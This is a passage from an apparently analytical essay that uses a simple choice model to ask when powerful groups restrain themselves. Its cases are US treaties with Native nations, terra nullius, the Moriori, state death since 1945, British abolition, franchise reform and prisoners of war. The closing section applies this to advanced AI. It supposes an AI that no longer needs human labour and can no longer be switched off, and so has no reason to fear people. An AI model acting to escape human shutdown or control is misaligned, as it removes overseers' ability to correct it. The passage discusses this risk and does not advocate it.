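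The model also shows why some nations fought when others sold. A simplified version leaves out the cost of fighting and the earlier violence. Let B be what living on the land is worth to the nation, V what the land is worth to the settlers, p the settlers' chance of winning a war, and γ how much the nation values settler money and goods, from 0 to 1. The nation accepts an offer M if γM is at least (1 − p)B. With B at 100, p at 0.5 and γ at 1, the nation will sell for 50. If V is 120, settlers gain 70 by buying and expect 60 from a war, so they buy. If γ is 0.5, the nation wants 100 for the same land, which leaves the settlers only 20, so they fight. Settlers therefore gain by making their neighbours dependent on them, for example by killing off the game they live on. The model shows this incentive, but not how often settlers acted on it.

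Two studies of treaties suggest that power affected the terms. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used software to measure how similar the wording was across nearly 600 agreements, including those made after Congress had abolished formal treaties. He then placed them on a scale from mild to harsh, based on what they required of the tribes, and used examples well known to historians to identify which end was harsh.

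The terms of US treaties with American Indians became markedly harsher in the 1820s. Spirling found little change in 1871, which historians had often treated as the turning point because the House of Representatives then gained a say in agreements that the president and Senate had previously made alone. In his summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), he attributes the 1820s shift to the growing power of the United States and the weakening of the tribes. He concludes that specific institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

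An explanation based on power fits the 1820s well. Britain had stopped backing Native nations against the United States after the War of 1812, and Spain gave up Florida in 1821, so many nations had lost their foreign protectors. In 1823 the Supreme Court confirmed that Native nations could sell their land only to the federal government, so they had no other buyer. But cotton was also making land in the South much more valuable, and white Americans increasingly wanted Native people removed altogether. The United States' power over Native nations, the gain from taking their land and hostility toward them all grew at about the same time, so Spirling's timeline can't separate their effects. He also measured what the treaties required, but the government often failed to deliver what it had promised in return.

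Spirling's conclusion about institutions is too broad for the evidence. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians dealt with the tribes but gave the tribes no new way to defend themselves. A better test came in 1832, when the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The United States still removed the Cherokee, which supports his conclusion. Yet in 2020 the same court relied on nineteenth-century treaties to rule that much of eastern Oklahoma was still a Native reservation for the purposes of criminal law. The treaties did little to protect the people who signed them, but their descendants could use them once American courts were willing to enforce them.

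### Land rights in New Zealand and Australia

Britain signed a treaty in 1840 that recognized Māori as the owners of New Zealand. It treated all of Australia as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to nobody, and this remained the law until 1992. The legal historian Stuart Banner asks why in *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005). Australia was the exception. By the mid-eighteenth century, British policy in North America was to buy land, and when James Cook sailed for the Pacific in 1768, the government told him to take possession of inhabited places only with the consent of the people there.

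Cook's reports changed this policy. He described Aboriginal people as few, uninterested in British goods, unlikely to fight and ignorant of farming. Educated Europeans believed that societies developed property in land only when they began to farm, so they inferred that people who didn't farm owned no land. A government committee asked the naturalist Joseph Banks, who had sailed with Cook, whether the inhabitants could stop 500 men from settling. Banks said they certainly couldn't. In 1787 the government told the colony's first governor to start farming as soon as he had secured his party against attack, and did not mention buying anything.

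Māori grew crops and were formidable fighters, so this comparison alone can't show whether they got a treaty because of their farming or their strength. Evidence from North America helps separate the two explanations.

| People | Farmed? | Could make conquest costly? | How colonizers got their land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori, 1840 | Yes | Yes | Purchase under a treaty |
| Aboriginal Australians, 1788 | No | Colonizers thought not | Seizure |
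| Nomadic nations of the Great Plains, early nineteenth century | No | Yes | Often purchase |
| Cherokee, 1830s | Yes | Much less than before | Forced removal under a disputed treaty |

The last two rows both suggest that a group's strength affected how it was treated. According to Banner, the American government bought land from nomads on the plains partly out of habit and partly because buying was cheaper than fighting. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and lost their land anyway. But colonizers' beliefs still affected how they took land. American officials felt they needed a signed treaty even with the Cherokee, whereas British officials in Australia didn't think there was anyone to sign one with.

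Who arrived first also mattered. Small groups of traders, whalers and missionaries settled in New Zealand before the British government arrived, and they had to buy land because they were too weak to take it. The first British settlement in Australia was a large, armed government expedition. The settlers' local strength could therefore have decided the policy in both places, even though Britain as a whole was far stronger than either Māori or Aboriginal Australians.

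Cook was right that Aboriginal people didn't farm, and they did put up less military resistance than Māori or Native Americans. But within months settlers found that there were far more Aboriginal people than he had thought, and that each group had its own territory. Some land passed from father to son. In 1835 a group of colonists bought more than half a million acres from several tribes in return for yearly payments of blankets, knives and other goods, though the government declared the purchase void.

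Values were changing too. In the 1830s a strong humanitarian movement helped to end slavery in most of the British Empire, and many of its supporters, including officials in London and members of Parliament, called terra nullius unjust. The doctrine survived anyway, mainly, Banner thinks, because every settler's title to land depended on it. Most critics asked only for compensation or reserves, and Aboriginal people got small reserves and no compensation. In terms of the choice rule, concern for Aboriginal people had grown, but so had the amount settlers stood to lose if the government acted on it. When Australia's High Court rejected terra nullius in 1992, it left in place the titles the government had already granted to private owners, so landowners had much less to lose.

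New Zealand's treaty didn't protect Māori land for long. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1860, and in the wars of that decade the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares. It took much more through purchases and a land court that broke up collective ownership. The treaty's text hadn't changed, but Māori had become less able to make the colonists respect it.

### The invasion of the Chatham Islands

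The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, almost 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand. They share Polynesian ancestry with Māori and probably came from New Zealand around 1500, according to the encyclopedia entry by Davis and Solomon. After fighting broke out between early groups of settlers, a chief named Nunuku forbade killing, and the islanders kept his law for centuries.

In the 1820s two Māori tribes from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, moved south under pressure from neighbours with muskets. An elder quoted in Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* recalled that they were persuaded to go on to the Chathams by a report that the islands were full of food and that the inhabitants, the Moriori, "do not understand how to fight, and they have no weapons". In late 1835 about 900 people crossed in two trips on a trading ship. Many arrived weak and sick, and the Moriori fed them and nursed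 them back to health.

The newcomers then walked across the islands, claiming the land. About a thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Disease, despair and further killings reduced the Moriori to 101 by 1862.

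Shared ancestry didn't protect the Moriori. But Moriori and Māori had been apart for more than three centuries and had developed different languages and customs, so the invaders may not have thought of the Moriori as relatives. The case is therefore weak evidence about how people treat close kin. The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, had themselves fled from other Māori, with whom they had much more in common than with the Moriori.

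Nunuku's law makes the invasion harder to explain by power alone. The Moriori had enough people to resist, but the invaders came from a society with recent experience of war, and nobody knows who would have won. In the choice rule, p was close to zero because the Moriori refused to punish anyone, and G was a good supply of food and land. Their values had removed much of the power they might have had. The law had worked for centuries because everyone on the islands accepted it, but it gave no protection against people who didn't. It may even have attracted the invaders, who went where they expected no resistance.

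The surviving Moriori worked as slaves, growing potatoes and other vegetables that their owners sold to whaling ships and in Australia. Like the people under Thompson's "rational slave-owner", the Moriori were useful enough to keep at work but had no way to demand payment.

Britain annexed the islands to New Zealand in 1842, but the government did nothing about the slavery until the late 1850s, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles historical claims. A magistrate proclaimed the Moriori free in 1863. In 1870, after most of the Māori had gone back to Taranaki, a land court awarded Māori more than 97% of the land because it gave great weight to conquests made before 1840. The Moriori, who had petitioned as the original inhabitants, got less than 3%. New Zealand apologized and agreed to pay NZ$18 million in a settlement that Moriori signed in 2020.

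### Small states before and after 1945

Barnett asked why the strong don't regularly take the property of small nations, but for much of modern history they did. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Of these, 66 had died, meaning they lost control of their foreign policy to another state, 50 of them through military force. Nearly all the violent deaths came before the end of the Second World War. The clearest later exceptions are South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and lost seven months later.

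States between two rivals were especially likely to die. Each rival may prefer to leave such a state alone but fear that the other will take it first. Strong states can therefore harm a weak one because they fear a third party, as happened at Melos.

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro use a broader definition of conquest that includes losing part of a country. They estimate that an average state's yearly risk of conquest fell from 1.33% between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. At those rates, a state's chance of escaping conquest for 50 years rose from about 51% to about 92%. The yearly risk fell by almost nine-tenths while the gaps in power between states remained enormous, which is evidence against the claim by defenders of the power view that the weak are never secure. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, most of them far too weak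 to defeat a great power.

Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and sometimes enforced. Hathaway and Shapiro date the norm to the 1928 treaty in which most states renounced war. But other things also changed around 1945.

Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and alliances extended nuclear protection to dozens of weaker states. This probably explains much of the peace in Europe. It explains less about Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, or about the many small African states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from a country that has them.

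Conquest may also have become less profitable. A modern economy depends on skilled workers and trade, which an invader can easily disrupt, and nationalism makes occupied people harder to rule. But in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman found that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in western Europe, could extract a great deal from industrial countries. Kuwait's oil was worth taking, and Iraq lost it because a coalition led by the United States drove its army out with the approval of the UN Security Council.

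Strong states have also continued to invade weak ones and replace their governments, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and the United States did in Panama in 1989. Fazal sees this as a sign that the norm matters, because the invaders went to war and then didn't annex the country. But they may equally have wanted obedience without having to govern. In either case, a state's survival doesn't show that it was treated well.

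Dan Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) that attempts to seize small pieces of territory remained common even after attempts to conquer whole states became rare. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was much larger than such seizures. Russia tried to capture the capital, and in September it announced the annexation of four regions in addition to Crimea, which it had taken in 2014. In October, 143 countries voted for a UN resolution condemning the annexations, and five voted against it.

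The norm against conquest didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. It may have helped Ukraine survive by giving other governments a reason to send weapons and money, though many of them also wanted to weaken Russia. Ukraine's survival depended mostly on its own army. Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion by joining NATO, which suggests that they trusted an alliance more than a norm. If the norm depends on American enforcement, a change in American policy could weaken it. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to an American ally.

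### Which cases get counted

The fall in conquest since 1945 is good evidence that a wide power gap doesn't have to end in conquest. It doesn't show which protection caused the fall, because the norm against conquest, the alliances and nuclear weapons all arrived within a few years of each other. The evidence from treaties suggests that when colonizers wanted land and faced few outside constraints, they offered worse terms as their neighbours grew weaker. These findings can both be true, since colonized peoples seldom had strong allies or a court that would enforce their rights.

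Standard lists of states leave out most of these peoples, which makes weak groups look safer than they were. For the years before 1920, the list that political scientists use most includes a state only if it had diplomats from both Britain and France. The Moriori therefore don't appear as a state that died in 1835, and the Cherokee don't appear either. In 2013, Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher compiled a broader list that adds more than a hundred states, many of them in Africa and Asia. Deaths after 1945 are also missed. East Timor's doesn't count, because hardly any countries had recognized it when Indonesia invaded in 1975, nine days after it declared independence.

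Choosing dramatic cases has the opposite effect. People remember Melos and the Chatham Islands because something terrible happened there, and few historians write about the years when a strong country left its neighbour alone. To find out whether power gaps cause conquest, we would have to compare all pairs of unequal groups, including those where nothing happened. The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848 and bought a further strip in 1853. It has taken almost no Mexican land since, although for most of that time it could have taken more far more easily than in 1848.

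The United States did not annex all of Mexico in 1848, but that restraint is poor evidence of goodwill. Some Americans wanted to take the whole country, and Senator John Calhoun was among those who objected. He argued that the United States had never admitted anyone but white people to its union and should not start with Mexicans. Mexico kept its independence partly because some powerful Americans looked down on its people and did not want them as fellow citizens.

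## Abolition, the vote and prisoners of war

A sacrifice by the strong is better evidence than American restraint towards Mexico that values can restrain them. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade may be the largest such sacrifice on record. In 1807 Parliament banned the slave trade throughout the British Empire, and for the next sixty years British governments pressed other countries to give it up too.

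### What the campaign cost

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

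| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

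These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlaps with the supplies for slave traders. More importantly, the patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05%. Most of the rest is income that Britain might have earned if it had kept trading in slaves, an amount nobody can know precisely.

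Britain still suffered losses. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. French and American observers suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas, but Kaufmann and Pape found no material benefit that could have paid for the patrols. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes, and the trade in other African goods that some campaigners had promised didn't develop.

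Britain's power affected how far it could pursue this aim. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. When it tried to check ships flying the American flag, the United States objected and Britain backed down.

### Williams and Drescher

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition served British economic interests. He thought the sugar colonies were already in decline, and that manufacturers who wanted free trade had turned against the planters' protected market. If he was right, the gain from exploitation (G in the choice rule) had shrunk until even a little concern for the slaves outweighed it.

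In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential when public pressure forced Parliament to end the trade. The figures collected by Kaufmann and Pape support him. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Kaufmann and Pape say the idea that slavery was in decline has been discredited.

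That doesn't refute everything Williams wrote. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of his argument, but thought Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between the profits of slavery and the structural weaknesses of the colonies. A letter to The New York Review of Books (1995) suggested that, although abolition may have been expensive, the people who voted for it may have believed it would cost them nothing, in which case it was partly a miscalculation.

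Kaufmann and Pape accept that leading abolitionists usually played down the cost of abolition. But their opponents publicized it energetically, and some supporters expected to pay. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlery makers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. By the 1840s the cost was plain to everyone. Duties that kept out cheaper slave-grown sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846.

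Parliament then gave way and in 1846 began removing the extra duties on foreign sugar. Brazil and Cuba expanded production, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year. Britons were now paying for a navy to stop the slave trade while buying the sugar that kept it going, much as Californians voted for cage-free eggs but bought ordinary ones.

### How a minority moved Parliament

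By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but hardly anyone acted against it before the 1780s. Most of the money and organization then came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England.

Their motives went beyond sympathy for Africans. Dissenters believed Africans were children of God but had little respect for African cultures. They also saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed Dissenters too. Many feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies as a sign that he had begun. Fear of divine punishment works like a sanction in the choice rule, but only on people who already believe slavery is a sin.

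Dissenters were never close to a majority. The three largest groups made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but after the Great Reform Act of 1832 Dissenters were an estimated 21% of voters. In elections between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart. A party leading by 53% to 47% would lose by 46% to 54% if a third of the Dissenters, or 7% of all voters, switched from it to its rival.

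Politicians therefore had good reason to keep the abolitionists happy, even if they didn't care about slavery. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. But the abolitionists agreed on little besides slavery and wouldn't compromise on it, so a party that wanted their support had to accept their terms. When a Whig government proposed to admit more foreign sugar in 1841, 33 of its own MPs deserted it and it fell.

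For many politicians, then, the difference was that ignoring the Dissenters' concern for slaves could now lose them votes. But some MPs seem to have shared that concern. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, which found that MPs supported the patrols mainly because of ideology. Conviction and electoral pressure are hard to separate, though, because a town with many Dissenters was also more likely to elect an MP who agreed with them.

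### Slave revolts

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony. France abolished slavery a few years later, but in 1802 Napoleon sent armies to the Caribbean and began restoring it. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves and yellow fever destroyed his army, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. In Guadeloupe, his troops crushed the resistance, and slavery lasted there until 1848. The French government had much the same aim in both colonies, so the outcomes differed mainly because of how much damage each population, with help from disease, could do to a French army.

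It is harder to tell how much revolts influenced Britain. The revolt in Saint-Domingue at first made British slavery more profitable, because it ruined the largest competing producer of sugar. It also showed planters what could happen to them. Williams considered revolts important, and argued that by 1833 Britain had to free the slaves or they would free themselves by revolt.

Tens of thousands of enslaved people joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned the House of Commons in 1832 that the colonies would face civil war unless slavery ended. Parliament passed an emancipation act the next year.

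The revolt raised the expected cost of keeping slavery, but Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on the disgust in Britain at the planters' response. The planters burned churches of the same denominations as many abolitionists. Earlier revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 hadn't led to emancipation, and Cuba responded to one in 1844 with harsh measures against free black people. This suggests that the Jamaican revolt succeeded partly because it came when the slaves' supporters in Britain were gaining votes.

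### Giving up power to avoid revolution

The act that gave Dissenters so many votes is puzzling because a Parliament of landowners agreed to share its power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote to prevent revolutions.

In their theory, elites extend the vote because poor people wouldn't believe a promise of money. Poor people can threaten a revolution only occasionally, perhaps during a slump, and they know the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. If the elite promises them 2 units a year but pays only when it is afraid, which happens one year in ten, the promise is worth an average of 0.2 units a year. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets poor people keep demanding the full amount in years when they can't threaten a revolution. The theory also implies that people who could revolt at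 any time might never get the vote, because the elite would have to keep paying them anyway.

The elite can also use force. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, include this choice in their version of the model. Let A be the elite's yearly income when it rules alone and D its income under democracy, and suppose it gets nothing after a revolution. If R is the chance of a successful revolution, the elite prefers sharing power to taking that risk when

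R ≥ (A − D)/A

It prefers sharing power to repression when repression costs more than

(A − D)/(1 − β)

where β is its patience. If A is 10, D is 8 and β is 0.9, the elite shares power when a revolution has at least a 20% chance of success and repression would cost more than 20. If democracy would reduce its income to 5, these figures rise to 50% and 50. An elite with more to lose is therefore more likely to send in soldiers. It has no concern for poor people in either case, and only the threat has changed.

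The threat of revolution is hard to measure when no revolution follows, so Aidt and Jensen used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. These should frighten a government and encourage its opponents. They studied 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938 and allowed for differences in income, schooling, urban population and war. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform that year. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year were 5%, 75% higher odds would make it about 8.4%.

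The spread of liberal ideas across Europe might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To test this, Aidt and Jensen controlled for anything that affected all the countries in the same year, and for the number of prominent liberal writers from each country. The link with revolutions remained, although some of the estimates became less certain. But the number of writers is a crude measure of whether rulers had changed their minds. Revolutions also had less effect on distant countries and on more unequal ones, as the model predicts, and this is better evidence for the theory.

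### The election of 1831

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies a single reform in more detail, the Great Reform Act, which increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The election of 1831 was effectively a referendum on the reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Between the 1830 and 1831 elections, riots by farm labourers, known as the Swing riots, spread across the English countryside.

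Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots had happened within ten kilometres of each of 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the 1831 results, allowing for how each place had voted in 1830. In their main estimates, each extra riot nearby went with a rise of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won. By these estimates, the riots explain about half of the reformers' overall gain. The riots didn't predict the 1830 result, when most of them hadn't happened yet, so they don't seem simply to have happened in places that already supported reform.

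Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. For one of them, Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, to predict how many riots it would have, because the riots began near there and spread along the roads. This works only if being near Sevenoaks affected votes through the riots alone, which is questionable because Sevenoaks is also near London.

The rioters were among the poorest people in England, and they gained little from the threat they posed. The Whig government put down their riots by force, and the Act didn't give farm labourers the vote. It gave the vote mainly to middle-class people with more property, whom the Whigs expected to support them. This makes sense if rulers wanted to win over the people most able to lead a revolution.

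A later study found that the threat mattered less. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examined the vote of March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 to 301. It found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and that MPs were more likely to vote for the bill if their county would gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on MPs, but unrest in the countryside did not. Rural riots may have frightened voters but not MPs. Because the bill passed by only one vote, any of the influences on MPs could have decided the result.

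### When the elite gains from reform

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that people who already had the vote could gain by extending it to others. When few people vote, a politician can win by giving favours to just over half of them. As more people vote, each favour becomes too small to matter, so politicians compete by offering things that everyone can use, such as clean water.

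Suppose a town has 10 voters and a budget of 10. A politician can either divide the money among 6 voters, who get 1.67 each, or build a sewer worth 1.2 to every resident. The 6 prefer the money, so the politician wins by offering it. The 10 voters get an average of 1 each, but 4 of them get nothing. If 100 people can vote, dividing the money among 51 of them gives each only 0.2, so all 51 prefer the sewer. The 10 original voters then get 1.2 each, which is more than their previous average, although the 6 who used to get the money are worse off.

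In this account, the elite does not have to be afraid or kind to share power, because it gains more from sharing than from ruling alone. That fits nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded cities badly needed sewers and water pipes. It explains less well why reforms tended to follow revolutions abroad. Both accounts may be partly right, since some voters could have wanted better government while others feared an uprising.

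Governments that feared revolution sometimes made concessions other than the vote. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that after the Bolshevik revolution, elites elsewhere expanded welfare programmes and shortened working hours to calm their workers. If workers distrusted every promise except the vote, these concessions shouldn't have calmed them. But once a pension scheme exists, it may be almost as hard to take away as the vote.

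### Why men gave women rights

A women's revolution was never a serious prospect, so fear of revolution does not explain well why men gave up their legal power over women. Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt proposed a different explanation in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), which concerns economic rights such as a wife's right to own property. Women in Britain and the United States generally won these rights well before the national vote.

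In their model, each man wants power over his own wife but prefers other men to have less power over theirs. He cares about his daughters, who will live under their husbands' authority. He also wants his grandchildren to be well educated, and in the model mothers care more than fathers about children's schooling. He can't keep his own power while taking it from his sons-in-law, because the same law applies to everybody.

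Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man would lose 10 as a husband if all wives had legal rights. If schooling has little economic value, he would gain 6 as a father and grandfather, so he would vote against the change. If schooling becomes more valuable, he would gain 14 and vote for it. He still wouldn't give up power over his wife if other husbands kept theirs, because that would do nothing for his daughters.

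The father cares about his daughters as much as before, but other men's power now does more harm to his own family. If he didn't care about his daughters at all, he would vote against the change however valuable schooling became. The model therefore depends on both care and self-interest, and it predicts that men will help women whose welfare they already care about.

The timing fits, since married women gained property rights as schooling expanded. Raquel Fernández found in *Women's Rights and Development* (2014) that American states where birth rates had fallen tended to reform earlier. Her related explanation is that men with fewer children leave each daughter more money and don't want a son-in-law to control it. But much else was changing in the same places, including women's ability to press their case. Men decide everything in Doepke and Tertilt's model, whereas English campaigners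 collected more than 20,000 signatures for a married women's property law in 1856.

Women's own organizations probably mattered more in winning the vote. Dawn Teele argued in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians supported women's suffrage when they needed new voters and a strong women's movement could help deliver them. British parties had made a similar bargain with the abolitionists, but the suffrage campaigners were asking for their own rights.

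### Prisoners of war

A prisoner of war can't resist his captors, but his safety may depend on whether his own army holds some of their soldiers. It may also depend on a treaty, on voters in the country that captured him, or on whether his captors see him as fully human. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing many wars.

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) compared how well governments obeyed these laws, including the rules on prisoners. According to Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, the data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow divided each war into pairs of opponents and scored each side's conduct on nine subjects.

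Morrow found that each side's conduct followed the other's more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty, so fear of retaliation was not all that mattered. Treaties were not enough on their own either, because ratification made democracies more likely to comply but made no difference to the behaviour of other governments.

Treaties therefore seem to help partly by making retaliation more predictable, since both sides know which acts count as violations. They are less effective where individual soldiers can more easily break the rules. A government can keep poison gas locked away, but it can't watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. The result for democracies is harder to interpret because Morrow sees ratification as a signal that a democracy intends to comply, so the ones that ratified might have behaved well without a treaty.

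In *Life and Death in Captivity* (2015), Geoffrey Wallace found that democracies generally treated prisoners of war better than other states did, but he attributed this more to leaders' fear of public criticism than to humane values. Where that fear was weak, democracies could be just as brutal. Treatment was also worse in long wars of attrition and in wars over territory. In the choice rule, G is larger in such wars, because a captor may hope to break the enemy's will or get rid of people who would resist annexation.

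Voters may object to the abuse of prisoners because they care about them or because they fear for their own captured soldiers, so public criticism and retaliation are not entirely separate. A war against an enemy that holds almost none of a democracy's soldiers would test more clearly whether democracy itself protects prisoners. Al-Qaeda held hardly any Americans after 2001. The American government denied that al-Qaeda members were entitled to be treated as prisoners of war, and the CIA tortured some of them. Democracy did little to protect these prisoners at first, although journalists, courts and Congress later helped to end the torture.

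About three million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers Germany captured in the Second World War died, compared with fewer than one in twenty of its British and American prisoners. This difference has too many possible causes to be a good test, even though the captors' values were nearly constant. Nazi ideology treated Slavs as inferior, Germany wanted Soviet land, the Soviet Union hadn't ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and German leaders expected such a quick victory that they saw no need to fear retaliation. Deaths among Soviet prisoners fell after early 1942, largely because Germany had begun to need their labour.

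Jewish prisoners provide a better comparison. The Germans routinely shot Jewish soldiers from the Soviet army, but most Jewish soldiers from the British and American armies survived in ordinary prison camps. Exceptions included the American prisoners, many of them Jewish, whom the Germans sent to a slave-labour camp at Berga. The Nazis wanted to kill Jews whatever uniform they wore, so kindness can't explain the difference. Britain and the United States held German prisoners and, like Germany, had ratified the convention. The threat of retaliation, the treaty or both protected prisoners whose captors placed no positive value on their welfare.

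Retaliation can also worsen the treatment of prisoners. In 1942 Germany chained more than a thousand prisoners, mostly Canadian and British, after attackers tied up some Germans during a raid on Dieppe. Britain and Canada chained German prisoners in return. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* notes that when governments revised the Geneva Conventions after the war, they removed open forms of reciprocity, such as reprisals. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that humane treatment still depends on each side expecting similar treatment from the other.

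### Whether costly moral action needs a committed faction

The British and American Jews in German camps were protected by their countries' armies. Africans on a slave ship had no such protection and nothing to offer British voters, so ending the trade depended on people in Britain who cared about it and had enough influence to act. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that a country rarely makes large sacrifices purely for foreigners. It is more likely to do so when a committed minority wants to reform its own society, sees the foreign cause as part of that reform, and has votes that the ruling politicians need.

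France is a partial exception. Its anti-slavery societies never had a mass following like Britain's, but the revolution of 1848 brought republicans to power, and they freed the slaves within months. A few committed people in office can evidently replace a large movement, at least for a short time. But commitment alone isn't enough. American abolitionists were as determined as the British ones, but slaveholders in the United States had far more wealth and political power, and it took a civil war to defeat them.

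Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive case they could find, and they acknowledge that one case can't show how often their explanation holds. A fair test would include committed minorities that failed and countries that made sacrifices without such a minority. They suggest studying Norway's development aid and the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz.

Relying on supporters among the strong also meant accepting their terms. Many British abolitionists wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers. Parliament was still full of property owners, and in 1833 it gave £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves. It also made most of the freed slaves work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years. The owners treated them no better, and apprenticeship ended in 1838 only after another round of petitions and public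 meetings in Britain.

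## Will people keep anything that AI systems need or fear?

Germany let fewer of its Soviet prisoners die once it needed their labour, and France lost Saint-Domingue because the people it wanted to re-enslave helped destroy its army. In many of the historical cases where a strong group held back, the weaker group had work to offer or could do damage. Advanced AI could leave people with neither advantage. A system that does every job more cheaply than people wouldn't need their work, and it would have no reason to fear them if they couldn't switch it off or defeat it.

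If AI stopped needing people while they could still shut it down, they could bargain by threatening to do so. If they lost control of it while it still needed their work, they could try withholding that work. They are in most danger once they have neither advantage, so it matters how long each is likely to last.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Economists who expect people to keep something to sell usually appeal to *comparative advantage*, a principle David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some tasks than in others.

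Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 machines, while a person can write 1 report or inspect 1 machine. In the time each takes to inspect a machine, the AI could write 10 reports and the person only 1. If the AI gives her 4 reports in exchange for an inspection, it comes out 6 reports ahead of doing the inspection itself, and she ends the hour with 4 reports instead of 1. Any rate between 1 and 10 reports per inspection leaves both better off.

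Thompson uses this principle to explain why a superintelligence would value human output. In a footnote, he suggests that it would have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering. The AI would then do better to let people produce the zinc, even if it could do so faster itself.

The principle doesn't determine how much people would earn. An hour of the person's inspecting saves the AI six minutes, so nobody will pay her more than the price of six minutes of AI time. She can earn up to $20 an hour if chips are scarce and AI time costs $200 an hour, but at most 50 cents if it costs $5. Inspecting is still her best option at the lower price, since an hour of writing reports would earn her at most 5 cents, but she can't live on 50 cents an hour unless food and rent have become very cheap. Thompson might reply that a superintelligence's time would be extremely valuable,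 which would keep her wage up. But then the land and electricity that could support more computers would be valuable too, and people need both to grow food, so food could become more expensive.

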